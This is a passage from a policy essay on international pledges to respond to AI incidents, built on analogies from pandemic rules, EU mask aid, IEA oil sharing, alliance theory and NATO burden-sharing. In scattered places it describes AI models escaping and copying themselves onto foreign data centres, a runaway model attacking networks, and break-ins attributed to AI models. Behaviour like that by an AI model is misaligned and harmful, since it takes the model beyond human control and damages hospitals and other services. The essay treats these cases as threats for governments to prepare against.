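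The restrictions also discouraged reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant, and their government promptly reported it. Within days, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for being good at genetic sequencing. If a home state promptly reported an AI incident, foreign governments might likewise ban its company's products, while a rival that kept quiet went on selling.

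### New rules for pandemics

States amended the health regulations in June 2024 to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except for states that rejected them, such as the United States. The committee cannot punish anyone, so the treaty still does little to deter a government that has a reason to report late.

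The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty and is not yet in force. The WHO's members adopted it in May 2025, after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. They left the hardest bargain for an annex, under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines and drugs that companies make from them. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, according to the Pan American Health Organization. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

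Negotiators missed their May 2026 target for finishing the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival African and European proposals that differ on who should hold the samples and data and when a company would owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should include complete standard contracts for manufacturers or only minimum terms. In November, governments reaffirmed a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

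The dispute is a warning for AI negotiators because developers' logs, like pathogen samples, may be held by one country that wants something in return for sharing them with others that need them. Governments wrote the general promises within about three years of starting, but more than six years after COVID-19 appeared, they still had not agreed on the terms for sharing samples.

### Italy's request for masks

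The European Union had a well-developed system for mutual aid when COVID-19 reached Italy. Under the Civil Protection Mechanism, a country in trouble sends a request to a 24-hour coordination centre in Brussels, which passes it to all the other participating countries. The system had worked well for forest fires and earthquakes. In late February 2020 Italy used it to ask for face masks, and no member state offered any.

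Other governments expected to need the masks themselves. In early March France requisitioned its supplies and Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, even to other EU members. A Chinese plane with medical experts and supplies landed in Rome on 12 March, to the embarrassment of European leaders. The Commission pressed governments to lift the bans, and help increased later in the month. France and Germany each donated about a million masks, German hospitals admitted Italian patients, and Romanian and Norwegian medical teams arrived in April. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, apologised to Italy for the slow start.

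The EU's reform focused on supplies. In March 2020 the Commission added a medical stockpile to rescEU, a common reserve created a year earlier mainly for firefighting aircraft. The EU paid for the equipment, a few countries stored it, and the Commission decided where to send it. The first masks went to Italy, Spain and Croatia in early May. A May 2021 law also let the Commission buy equipment itself in urgent cases.

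A common stockpile takes the decision to share away from governments worried about shortages at home. In February, a minister who sent masks to Italy would have been taking them from his own country's hospitals. Once the EU owned a reserve, it could send masks to Italy without taking them from any country's hospitals, although the first stocks were small and came after the worst weeks in northern Italy.

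### An oil trigger that nobody pulled

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. The OECD, a group of industrial countries, could respond only by unanimous decision, which prevented it from acting. The following year, 16 countries signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* and created the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. (The IEA deals with energy in general and is separate from the IAEA.) Each member promised to hold emergency reserves equal to 60 days of net oil imports, later raised to 90.

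The agreement also contains one of the most automatic triggers in any treaty of this kind. If the group loses 7 per cent of its oil supply, members must cut consumption and share what remains. If one country loses more than 7 per cent of its normal consumption, it absorbs the first 7 per cent and the others make up the rest in proportion to their past consumption. IEA staff decide whether a loss has reached the threshold. Sharing then begins within 24 days unless members vote to block it. Blocking requires about three quarters of the countries, together holding at least 60 per cent of the votes, so the United States could not do it alone. According to the IEA's own history of its first twenty years, the founders wanted a technical decision because the need for a political one had prevented joint action in 1973.

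The first test came when the revolution in Iran stopped the country's oil exports in December 1978. By March 1979 the loss was below 7 per cent for the group as a whole, though some members had lost more. Members agreed to reduce demand by about 5 per cent, but oil prices still doubled in 1979. They described the agreement as a political commitment, not a legal one, and did not assign each country a share of the reduction. According to the IEA's own history, this made it hard to hold anyone accountable.

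In May 1979 Sweden asked the IEA to start sharing oil because its supply losses had passed the 7 per cent trigger, the only formal request recorded in the history. The governing board found too little support for the request and sent it back to the staff for further study. The staff attributed the shortage to special conditions, including a hard winter, reduced Soviet deliveries and price controls. At the Swedish government's request, several large oil companies said they were willing to consider helping, and the shortage then eased. The numerical trigger had not kept politics out of the decision, because governments could still argue about what had caused the losses.

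In 1981 GAO, the American government's auditor, also questioned whether the oil-sharing system could work at all. It pointed to errors in the data, misleading figures for emergency stocks and the lack of a full procedure for price disputes. GAO had good reason to look closely, because the United States would have had to divert imports to its partners in most shortages.

The IEA's members concluded from 1979 that a loss of less than 7 per cent of oil supply could still do severe economic damage. In 1981 and 1984 they agreed on a looser system, in which the board must meet promptly in a serious disruption and may coordinate the release of stocks. All members must contribute, but they can choose between releasing oil and other measures, such as cutting demand. The new system requires a political decision each time, which the founders had tried to avoid.

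Members have nonetheless used it repeatedly, beginning with the Gulf War in January 1991, when they assigned each country a specific contribution. They released stocks again in 2005, when hurricanes damaged American refineries and platforms and other members sent fuel to the United States. They did so again in 2011, during the war in Libya, and twice in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

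The largest test began on 28 February 2026 with the war in Iran. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, and the war cut exports through it by more than 90 per cent. On 11 March, 11 days after the war began, all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than in any earlier action (IEA, 2026). European allies that had stayed out of the war still contributed, presumably because high oil prices hurt them too.

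A rough calculation suggests that the 1974 trigger could have applied. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels a day, so a loss of about 18 million would be well above 7 per cent, even if producers rerouted some oil through pipelines. Members still chose the looser system, which let them decide how fast to release the oil and act without first calculating each country's entitlement.

A list that the IEA (2026) published shortly afterwards shows specific pledges from 30 countries totalling 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. About 28 million of the barrels were extra production by Canada and Mexico, not stocks. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October and planned to release another 100 million. Members were keeping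 their promise well by the standards of most alliances.

But the oil came slowly for an emergency. It averaged 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, replacing about a twelfth of the initial loss. Diesel became especially scarce, partly because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. The U.S. price of diesel reached a record $6.52 a gallon in September, according to the Associated Press' *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026).

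President Trump then said several times that he was considering a ban on diesel exports, which would have hit Europe hard. On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels and not to restrict energy exports to one another. Trump told reporters that he had never intended a ban. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (2026) called the agreement a political statement meant to dissuade him, not a binding commitment. It was also unclear whether the 100 million barrels were new or were what remained of the March pledge. The IEA gave a similar figure when it agreed on 7 October to speed up releases, and *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that some governments and analysts doubted this was new oil.

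IEA members still had roughly 1.1 billion barrels in reserve, according to *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their ability to respond to another disruption depends on refilling and maintaining the stocks. A federal watchdog has warned that the American reserve is ageing and shrinking and has no target size, according to *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026).

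### Did preparation matter more than legal wording?

Nigeria had the same duties under the health regulations in 2014 as Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, but it also had an emergency centre and trained staff from its campaign against polio. When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July, the polio team took over the search for people he had met. Nigeria had 20 cases and 8 deaths. It was also lucky that a hospital suspected Ebola early and kept the patient in. The other three countries had no comparable team, and the virus had already been spreading there for months.

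Members of the oil agreement have never used its strict rules on sharing, but they have drawn on their stocks six times. Those stocks exist largely because the agreement also strictly requires members to hold 90 days of imports, so legal wording mattered a good deal when it specified what governments had to prepare. This requirement is also easy to check in peacetime. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes reviews of each member's arrangements every five years and regular exercises since 2002.

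The health regulations also required states to prepare, but this worked much less well. Governments were supposed to have basic systems for detecting and handling outbreaks by 2012, but by late 2014 only 64 reported having them. Many poor countries lacked the money, and states mostly assessed themselves. Outside scores could mislead too. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries for an epidemic, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. Oil stocks are better evidence of preparation than a score, though even they show only that a government is able to help.

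Promises of help are also less reliable when many countries need the same help at once. Goiânia's doctors needed specialists whom no other country urgently needed, whereas in March 2020 every European country wanted masks. If an AI system damaged one country's power grid, its partners could probably spare engineers. If a flaw in a widely used model disrupted hospitals everywhere, each government would want its engineers at home, and a promise to send them would be about as reliable as Europe's mutual aid was for Italy. A standing team that no single government controlled would avoid part of this problem, as rescEU did for masks.

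Preparation has done less to make states report emergencies quickly. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout, European stations found the ruthenium, and the WHO spotted Wuhan's notice online, all without a formal notification from the state where the danger began. Outsiders would often be unable to detect an AI incident themselves, since a break-in can leave few traces that even the victim notices, as Services Australia found. An AI pledge would therefore depend more on the home state's willingness to report than the nuclear convention does.

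## Would states fear being deserted or being dragged in?

A government that signs a joint-response pledge has to worry both that its partners will desert it (abandonment) and that they will drag it into a response it doesn't want (entrapment). Countries that host leading AI developers would mostly fear entrapment, while countries that only use the models would mostly fear abandonment. This makes a firm promise hard to negotiate, because the host countries would most like to avoid the terms that would reassure the user countries.

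### The alliance security dilemma

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that when a state reduces its risk of being dragged into an ally's war (entrapment), it tends to raise its risk of being deserted (abandonment), and vice versa. Firm support reassures the ally but may make it more stubborn and aggressive, and so more likely to get into a war that the supporter has to join. Keeping some distance encourages the ally to be careful, but the ally may decide that the alliance is worth little and desert.

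The need to deter an enemy makes it harder to choose how firmly to commit to an ally. According to Snyder, a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, but a firm one deters the enemy better. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wanted to restrain France and Russia without losing them, and to deter Germany without provoking it. He avoided a clear commitment, and by the time he warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, it was too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have prevented the war.

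Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in NATO during the Cold War because Western Europe had no realistic alternative to American protection and the United States had its own strategic reasons to provide it. Countries that depend on AI models from one or two foreign suppliers also have few alternatives, so they could not easily threaten to leave a pledge. The suppliers' home state would then worry less about losing them, but they would still fear that it might desert them or drag them in.

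### Entrapment and ordinary entanglement

Researchers who count cases of entrapment usually define it narrowly. The political scientist Tongfi Kim calls it "entanglement" when an alliance compels a state to give costly help it would rather not give, even if its ally did nothing wrong. He reserves "entrapment" for cases where the ally caused the trouble through a risky or aggressive policy that the alliance agreement did not provide for. In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) apply a stricter test, under which the promise of help must embolden the ally to start a war and the partner must then join it unwillingly.

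Suppose a flaw in a foreign AI model disrupts a country's hospitals, and the country's partners have to suspend the model even though it works well for them. This would be entanglement, and it would be entrapment if the country had connected its hospitals to the model without a backup because it was counting on its partners to step in.

A government could break its promise to avoid being entrapped in an ally's war. A common explanation for why it might not is that it values the survival of the alliance more than it dislikes the war. Alexander Lanoszka adds that treaties are not the only cause of entrapment. Concern for its reputation, the balance of power or ideological sympathy with the partner can also draw a state in.

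### How often allies have dragged in the United States

In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined how far formal alliances had driven American involvement in each US military conflict since 1948. The United States had more than 60 allies over those 65 years, but he found only five episodes in which an alliance even appeared to have pulled it in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considers even these doubtful, because the United States had other reasons to get involved, limited its support, or was restrained by its allies.

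Beckley also found at least four conflicts in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and another seven in which the United States broke a commitment, restrained an ally or did both. American leaders were often the most eager to fight and pressed reluctant allies to join them.

A count of conflicts gives the Vietnam War, in which more than 58,000 Americans died, the same weight as a brief naval standoff. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner, who called Vietnam a "pretty big exception" to Beckley's finding. A government would have good reason to fear a pledge that caused trouble on that scale even once in fifty years.

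Researchers also disagree about which conflicts belong on the list. In an evidence review for RAND, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) concluded that entanglement contributed to American involvement in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and in two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. American leaders either wanted to protect their reputation for keeping commitments or had come to treat an ally's interests as their own. But scholars had not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by an American promise.

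Beckley's method would have trouble detecting some of this influence. If an ally persuades American leaders that a local threat endangers the United States too, the war that follows looks like one fought for American interests. The low count may also reflect precautions, since Beckley reports that American officials put loopholes in treaties and avoided burdensome commitments. His evidence suggests that a powerful and careful state can manage the risk of entrapment, but a weaker state with less say over the treaty's wording might not manage it as well.

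Small allies may be less reckless than their reputation suggests. In *Dangerous allies?*, Banka (2025) examined whether American protection has led Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to provoke Russia. He found that they had avoided escalation in tense moments, largely because Russia is so much stronger. But he accepts that the United States has taken on heavier burdens in the region than it expected when the alliance began. An AI pledge could grow in the same way, from sharing warnings to ordering shutdowns, without governments deciding to accept the larger obligation.

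Informal commitments may be especially likely to grow. In January 1854 Britain sent its fleet into the Black Sea to protect the Ottoman Empire from Russia, although no treaty required it to, and it was soon fighting the Crimean War. A treaty at least specifies where a state's obligations end. Governments that prefer a loose political declaration on AI because it seems safer may therefore be taking on more risk than they expect.

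### Conditional and ambiguous promises

States often qualify their promises to avoid being dragged into an ally's conflict. Benson's *Constructing International Security* classifies 259 alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their allies. In 74 of them, members promised to defend an ally no matter what. In 139, they promised to do so only if an outsider started the conflict, and the other 46 left it unclear whether members had to intervene at all.

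The 1954 treaty between the United States and Taiwan was deliberately ambiguous. It covered Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement", which left open whether the United States would fight for the small islands close to the Chinese coast. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, could have used those islands to provoke China, and it would have been hard to tell who had started the fighting. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the policy "deterrence by uncertainty". According to Benson, such uncertainty can restrain both the ally, which cannot count on help, and the enemy, which cannot rule it out.

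Schelling disagreed, arguing that a visible loophole makes a threat less credible. Ambiguity may also fail to keep a state out of a crisis, as in 1958, when the United States helped Taiwan hold the same islands. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* treats the episode as a sign that ambiguity has limits, and argues that leaders may join a conflict because they fear that inaction will damage their credibility.

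There is better evidence for clear conditions. *Ally provocateur* examines revisionist states, which are dissatisfied with how territory or another disputed good is divided. It finds that those with an unconditional promise of help were more likely to start militarised conflicts than those with a conditional promise or none. An earlier study found no such effect, but it grouped conditional and unconditional defence pacts together. The wording of a promise may therefore influence how partners behave before a crisis, even though it has poorly predicted how much help they get during one.

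The wording may not fully explain the difference. Benson and colleagues explain that states tend to give unconditional promises when they think an ally needs the freedom to provoke its enemy. These states may therefore have intended some of the conflicts that followed.

Conditions also give a state grounds for staying out when its partner is desperate. In autumn 2020, Russia declined to fight for Armenia against Azerbaijan because its treaty with Armenia covered only Armenian territory and the war was in Nagorno-Karabakh, and Armenia lost.

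Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, thinks a state is justified in breaking a promise of defence if it reasonably believes that entrapment is likely and imminent, and cannot reduce the risk by raising its concerns with the ally. An AI pledge could turn the second condition into a procedure by requiring a government that considered a partner reckless to complain in advance. The government could not first raise the matter once the partner's hospitals were failing.

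### What three kinds of state would fear

The fears of being deserted and of being dragged in would take different forms depending on a country's role in the AI industry. The United States has all three roles, but many countries have only one or two.

| Kind of state | Fear of desertion | Fear of being dragged in |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts frontier developers | Partners will not remove copies of an escaped model from their data centres | It will have to stop a leading company's product over a weak or self-interested claim |
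| Hosts data centres | The home state will not explain how to recognise the system | It will have to cut off paying customers in an incident that harmed nobody at home |
| Only uses the models | The home state will leave the system running, withhold logs or keep defensive tools for itself | It will have to switch off systems its economy needs, or punish the wrong country |

A state that hosts frontier developers would bear much of the cost of a shutdown, while the partner that asked for it might bear very little. That partner has a reason to ask early and often, and a stronger one if it hosts a competing developer whose sales would rise. The home state would therefore want a narrow trigger and the final say over any shutdown, and its partners would see both as ways to desert them.

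But the home state would also need help to remove copies of an escaped model from servers abroad, which gives countries with large data centres something to bargain with. In Snyder's history of the years before 1914, bargaining power affected which ally promised more. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it strengthened that alliance by increasing its own commitment. France was in the stronger position with Britain, so it obtained a firmer British commitment. A country with large data centres could offer to remove copies quickly if the home state promised to share logs.

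It would need those logs because a government can order a data centre to switch off its machines but may not know which ones are running the escaped model. Without technical details from the developer, it might have to choose between doing nothing and closing the whole site, which could cut off banks and hospitals in several countries. Frequent closures would also discourage the investment that many governments are trying to attract. A data-centre state could also face mistaken retaliation if a cyberattack appeared to come from its territory.

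For a country that only uses the models, desertion is the more obvious danger. The home state might judge that a week of disruption in a foreign health service did not justify stopping a product that millions of its own citizens used. It might hand over logs with the important parts missing. It could also keep defensive tools to itself, such as a model that finds and repairs the flaws an attacker is using, as France and Germany kept their masks in early March 2020. Its officials might say, sincerely, that they had to protect their own networks first.

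However, a shutdown can hurt a user state as much as a refusal to order one. If the home state suspended a model to protect hospitals in one country, hospitals that depended on it elsewhere would lose it too. The home state could do this without any pledge. A pledge might help those other hospitals if it required some warning, or a limited suspension where that would be enough.

User states might also have to join retaliation against a country that had done nothing. AI incidents are easy to misread in the first few days. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took five days to confirm that its models were responsible. If the victim had been a government with a hostile neighbour, its allies might have spent those days discussing sanctions against the neighbour. Beckley found that American leaders often talked reluctant allies into fighting, which suggests that small states should also worry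 about being dragged in by their strongest partner, not only by the victim.

Weaker states can fear being deserted and being dragged in at the same time. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines how South Korea coped with both fears during the nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In a survey of South Koreans for Leppo's dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, an unreliable ally reduced trust in the agreement and made people want less military integration. A country that distrusted an AI home state might likewise reduce its dependence, for example by keeping a second supplier or training hospital staff to work without the model. This would be expensive, but it would make desertion or a sudden shutdown less harmful.

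### Would promised help make states careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk because others have promised to bear part of the loss. An insured driver may drive less carefully, and an ally with a guarantee may bargain more aggressively. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) accept that alliances create moral hazard but show that it can sometimes prevent a war.

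In the model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a target. If it does, the target can fight or give up what the challenger wants. Before any crisis, the target and another threatened state can promise to aid each other in case of war. The aid makes fighting more attractive, so the target will fight in some cases where it would otherwise have given in. The outcome then depends on whether the challenger would lose more than it gained from a war.

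Suppose the challenger demands something worth 60. In a war, it would take 30 from the target on average, before counting either side's costs of fighting. The target's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the target knows it. Without aid, the target fights if that cost is below 30, because it would then lose less on average than the 60 it would lose by conceding. A promise of 60 in aid raises the limit to 90.

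| Challenger's cost of war | Aid promised | Chance the target would fight | Value of a threat to the challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 30% | 39 | Threat, with a 30% chance of war |
| 40 | 60 | 90% | −3 | No threat and no war |
| 20 | 0 | 30% | 45 | Threat, with a 30% chance of war |
| 20 | 60 | 90% | 15 | Threat, with a 90% chance of war |

In the model, a challenger that would suffer losses of 40 in a war expects to end up 10 worse off by fighting. It makes threats only because the target will probably give in. A partner's promise of aid removes that hope, so the challenger makes no threat and the partner never has to help. When the losses would be only 20, the challenger is willing to fight, so the same promise triples the chance of war and the partner usually has to help. If neither state can deter its challenger, the model predicts that they will promise each other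 nothing.

Much of an AI pledge would resemble the second case, because a malfunction involves no challenger to deter, and a promise of help can still make people less careful.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Aid in the basic model only compensates the target for fighting. When the model is extended to include aid that improves the target's chance of winning, states form alliances more easily. Sending engineers to stop a malfunction is closer to this kind of aid than to an insurance payment, because it reduces the total damage. Money sent afterwards only moves the loss from one country to another, so it brings less benefit but could make the recipient just as careless.

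The model predicts that two states will still reach a deal if aid can deter attacks on only one of them. In return for protection, that state supports its partner in wars the alliance cannot prevent. Similarly, a government that wanted allies against AI-assisted attacks could offer them help with accidents.

### Careless companies and conditional help

The promise of foreign help may make a developer less careful, much as insurance may make a driver less careful. Suppose extra testing costs a company 5 and cuts the chance of an incident from 10 to 4 per cent. If an incident would cost the company 100, testing saves it 6 on average, so it is worth doing. Now suppose foreign governments promise help that would reduce the company's loss to 70. Testing then saves the company only 4.2, so it skips the testing. This leaves the company slightly better off, but the combined expected cost to the company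 and its helpers rises from 9 to 10.

Making the help conditional on testing would solve the problem in this example, because the company would then expect to pay 7.8 if it tested and 10 if it did not.

The example assumes that the company would pay for all the damage, but much of the harm from an AI incident falls on other people. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the Medicare break-in. If the company in the example expected to pay only 50 of the 100, it would skip the testing even without a pledge, because testing would save it just 3. A promise of help is unlikely to make a company less careful about losses it never expected to bear. For many developers, weak liability is probably a bigger problem than moral hazard.

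Governments could become careless too. A home state might regulate its developers more lightly if it expected partners to help deal with any incidents they caused. A user state might put off repairing old software, like the flawed portal at Services Australia. It probably wouldn't delay much, since its own citizens would suffer first. Fear of suffering first also seems to have kept the Baltic states cautious.

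A pledge could therefore offer full help only to states that met certain safety standards. A home state might have to require its developers to test their models before release, keep a working way to shut them down and report incidents by a deadline. User states might have to repair known flaws and maintain backups for essential services. The oil agreement's rule on emergency stocks served a similar purpose. The 7 per cent loss that a country had to absorb itself worked like the excess on an insurance policy.

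Military alliances make help conditional on who started the fighting, so an ally that misbehaves loses protection. An AI incident, however, can harm a country other than the one at fault. If a careless American developer's model damaged hospitals in Kenya, withholding help because the United States had missed a safety standard would punish Kenyan patients. Partners would do better to help the victim at once and apply the conditions to the careless government, for example by refusing to share its costs afterwards.

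The threat to withhold help from a careless home state may not be believable. If its runaway model were also attacking its partners' networks, they would help to stop the model whether or not the home state had met the standards, and the home state would know this in advance. Conditions are more convincing when they apply to something partners can withhold without harming themselves, such as money after an incident or access to joint tools before one. The United States has used military and economic aid in this way to restrain its allies, but Priebe and colleagues found that this sometimes failed. A small user state would have much less to withhold from the United States.

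Conditions on safety would also bring back the fear of desertion. After an incident, a government reluctant to help could almost always find some software its partner had failed to update and use that as an excuse. Partners could limit this by inspecting one another regularly, as the oil agreement's members do, and treating a state that passed its latest inspection as eligible for help until the next one.

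## Who would bear the cost?

Preparing a joint response costs money long before anything goes wrong. Governments have to keep engineers on call, watch data centres and pay for the inspections needed to make promises of help conditional on safety. Much of this spending protects every state that joins the pledge, so each government is tempted to contribute less than its share and rely on the others, which economists call free-riding.

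### Why the largest member pays the most

In the 1960s the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than most of its European allies did, although they were much closer to the Soviet army. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained this by treating deterrence as a public good, meaning that an alliance cannot easily exclude a member from it and can usually protect one more country at little extra cost. Each ally pays the full cost of whatever it adds but gets only part of the benefit, so it adds too little. The ally that values protection most contributes the most, which may leave smaller allies with no reason to add anything.

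Suppose a large, a medium-sized and a small state are building capacity to respond to AI incidents. Each unit costs 1, and all three benefit from the total, Q. A state's benefit is

v · ln(Q)

where v is how highly it values protection and ln is the natural logarithm. This makes each unit worth less than the one before. When the total is Q, one more unit is worth about v/Q. Let v be 60 for the large state, 30 for the medium-sized one and 10 for the small one.

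The large state buys until the total reaches 60, when another unit is worth exactly what it costs. Another unit is then worth only 0.5 to the medium-sized state and 0.17 to the small one, so they buy nothing. The large state pays the full cost and gets 60 per cent of the benefit. But another unit is worth 1.67 to the three states together, so as a group they would do better if the total reached 100.

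They could build 100 units and split the whole cost in proportion to their benefits, but the two smaller states would refuse. The medium-sized state would pay 30 for extra protection worth 15 to it, and the small state would pay 10 for extra protection worth 5. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended sharing the cost of additional units instead. If the large state still pays for the first 60 and the three split only the other 40, they all gain.

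| State | Value of going from 60 to 100 | Share of the extra 40 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 30.6 | 24 | 6.6 |
| Medium-sized | 15.3 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Small | 5.1 | 4 | 1.1 |

The large state could try to get a better deal by cutting its own capacity before the talks. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that such threats would work, because the large state would suffer most from the lost protection.

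They also expected free-riding to fade in an extreme emergency, when countries want all the protection they can get. Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew. An AI incident that endangered every country might have a similar effect, so free-riding probably threatens preparation more than the response.

### Weakest links and best efforts

The example assumes that contributions add up, as soldiers or engineers roughly do. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some kinds of protection work differently. If people on a low-lying island each build a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines whether the island floods. With other dangers, a single success protects everyone. The economist Scott Barrett later applied this distinction to global problems. Smallpox eradication depended on the last country where the virus was still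 spreading, but one country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world.

The same three states behave quite differently in these cases.

| What determines protection | What the states supply on their own | What would be best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 60 from the large state, nothing from the others | 100 in total |
| The weakest member | At most 10 each | About 33 each |
| The best single effort | 60 from the large state, nothing from the others | 100 from one state |

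If safety depends on the weakest member, the small state stops at 10, and anything above 10 from the others would be wasted. Raising all three to 33 would cost each of them another 23, and would be worth 72 to the large state but only 12 to the small one. The large state could pay the small state's extra cost as well as its own and come out about 26 ahead. A rich country may therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a poor country's defences.

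If one best effort is enough, the large state will probably supply 60 alone. But if the medium-sized state has already built 30, the large state might make do with that, because it would have to spend 60 on a better version that would be worth only 42 more to it than the existing one. The group would then have even less protection.

A joint response to AI incidents would include tasks of several kinds:

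- **Developing a countermeasure**, such as a tool that recognises copies of an escaped model, mostly depends on the best single effort. One good tool could work everywhere, and a second, worse one would add little.
- **Monitoring data centres** mostly depends on the weakest member. An escaped model needs only one place to run where nobody is looking. But if it needs a great deal of computing power to do harm, every site that excludes it helps.
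- **Securing model weights** depends on the least protected developer among those with similarly dangerous models, since a thief can choose where to steal. Countries without such developers have nothing to secure.
- **Patching infrastructure** mainly protects the country that does it. The benefit to others is smaller, though real, because attackers can use one country's compromised computers to reach another's.

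An owner can withhold countermeasures, unlike the public good in Olson and Zeckhauser's model. User states would fear this, so a pledge on countermeasures would need to guarantee access more than raise money. Monitoring and securing model weights, by contrast, require spending in places where people can least afford it or care least about it.

### What NATO's record shows

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Portugal, an obvious exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, partly to suppress an independence movement in Angola.

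They found the opposite pattern for NATO's common pipelines and supply depots, whose costs members split by negotiated percentages. Relative to national income, Norway's share of these costs in 1960 was about seven times that of the United States. This fits their advice to share the cost of additional units. However, the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the host countries' property, which gave some small members another reason to pay.

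The link between size and military spending later weakened. *Free-Riding in Alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) reports that Todd Sandler and a co-author put the correlation at 0.32 in 1960 and 0.10 in 1975. Sandler attributed the drop to NATO relying less on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which protects all allies at once, and more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the country that has them. When protection is less shared, a small state has to buy its own. Patching also mainly protects the country that does it, so governments may need less outside encouragement to patch.

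Plümper and Neumayer objected to comparing spending levels, because the United States has military interests around the world and would spend more than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. They looked instead at how 12 smaller allies changed their spending between 1956 and 1988. If American and Soviet spending both grew by 3 per cent in a year, an ally whose spending typically grew by less was free-riding. In years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending, an ally could also do its part by responding to the Soviet increase.

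By this test, every ally except Portugal was free-riding, though the result for West Germany was uncertain. Among these allies, the smaller ones did not free-ride more than the larger ones, contrary to Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. Location mattered more than size. Leaving out Portugal, countries that bordered the Warsaw Pact, or were less than 150 miles from it by sea, free-rode less. The researchers acknowledge that an ally that started with very low spending could pass the test just by keeping pace.

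Scholars also disagree about what counts as free-riding. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, notes that the term intuitively describes states that contribute nothing, which few allies do. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* counts peacekeeping, global health spending and development aid as contributions, as well as military budgets. A country with no AI developers might similarly contribute to a pledge by training foreign hospital staff or hosting a monitoring centre.

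### Spending targets

NATO has tried to limit free-riding by setting spending targets. Its defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence, and its leaders made a similar commitment in 2014. Spending by the European allies and Canada rose from 1.4 per cent of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to NATO (2026).

It is hard to say how much of the increase the target caused, because Russia's attacks on Ukraine also gave the allies a reason to spend more, and American presidents pressed them to. The highest spenders are mostly near Russia. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) lists Lithuania at 5.33 per cent, Estonia at 5.11, Latvia at 4.92 and Poland at 4.68. All four have small or medium-sized economies by NATO's standards, which fits Plümper and Neumayer's finding better than the original theory.

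The target also seems to have influenced how governments reported their spending. In figures from March 2026, ten countries, including Czechia, Slovenia and Albania, had spent between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. By July, NATO had replaced planned spending with actual spending, and ICDS reports that the figures for these three had fallen to 1.86, 1.57 and 1.48 per cent.

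In The Hague in 2025, NATO allies set a goal of spending 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for related purposes such as protecting critical infrastructure and defending networks. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that five allies will reach the 3.5 per cent target in 2026 and 17 will reach the looser 1.5 per cent target. Governments could probably count some preparations for AI incidents towards the looser target, which would make them easier to fund but also let governments relabel existing projects.

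The European allies and Canada are expected to account for 42.7 per cent of NATO's spending in 2026, up from 30.3 per cent in 2021. ICDS thinks they could overtake the United States by the end of the decade if trends continue. Defence analysts at Janes are less optimistic and forecast that members other than the United States will spend an average of only 2.5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2030.

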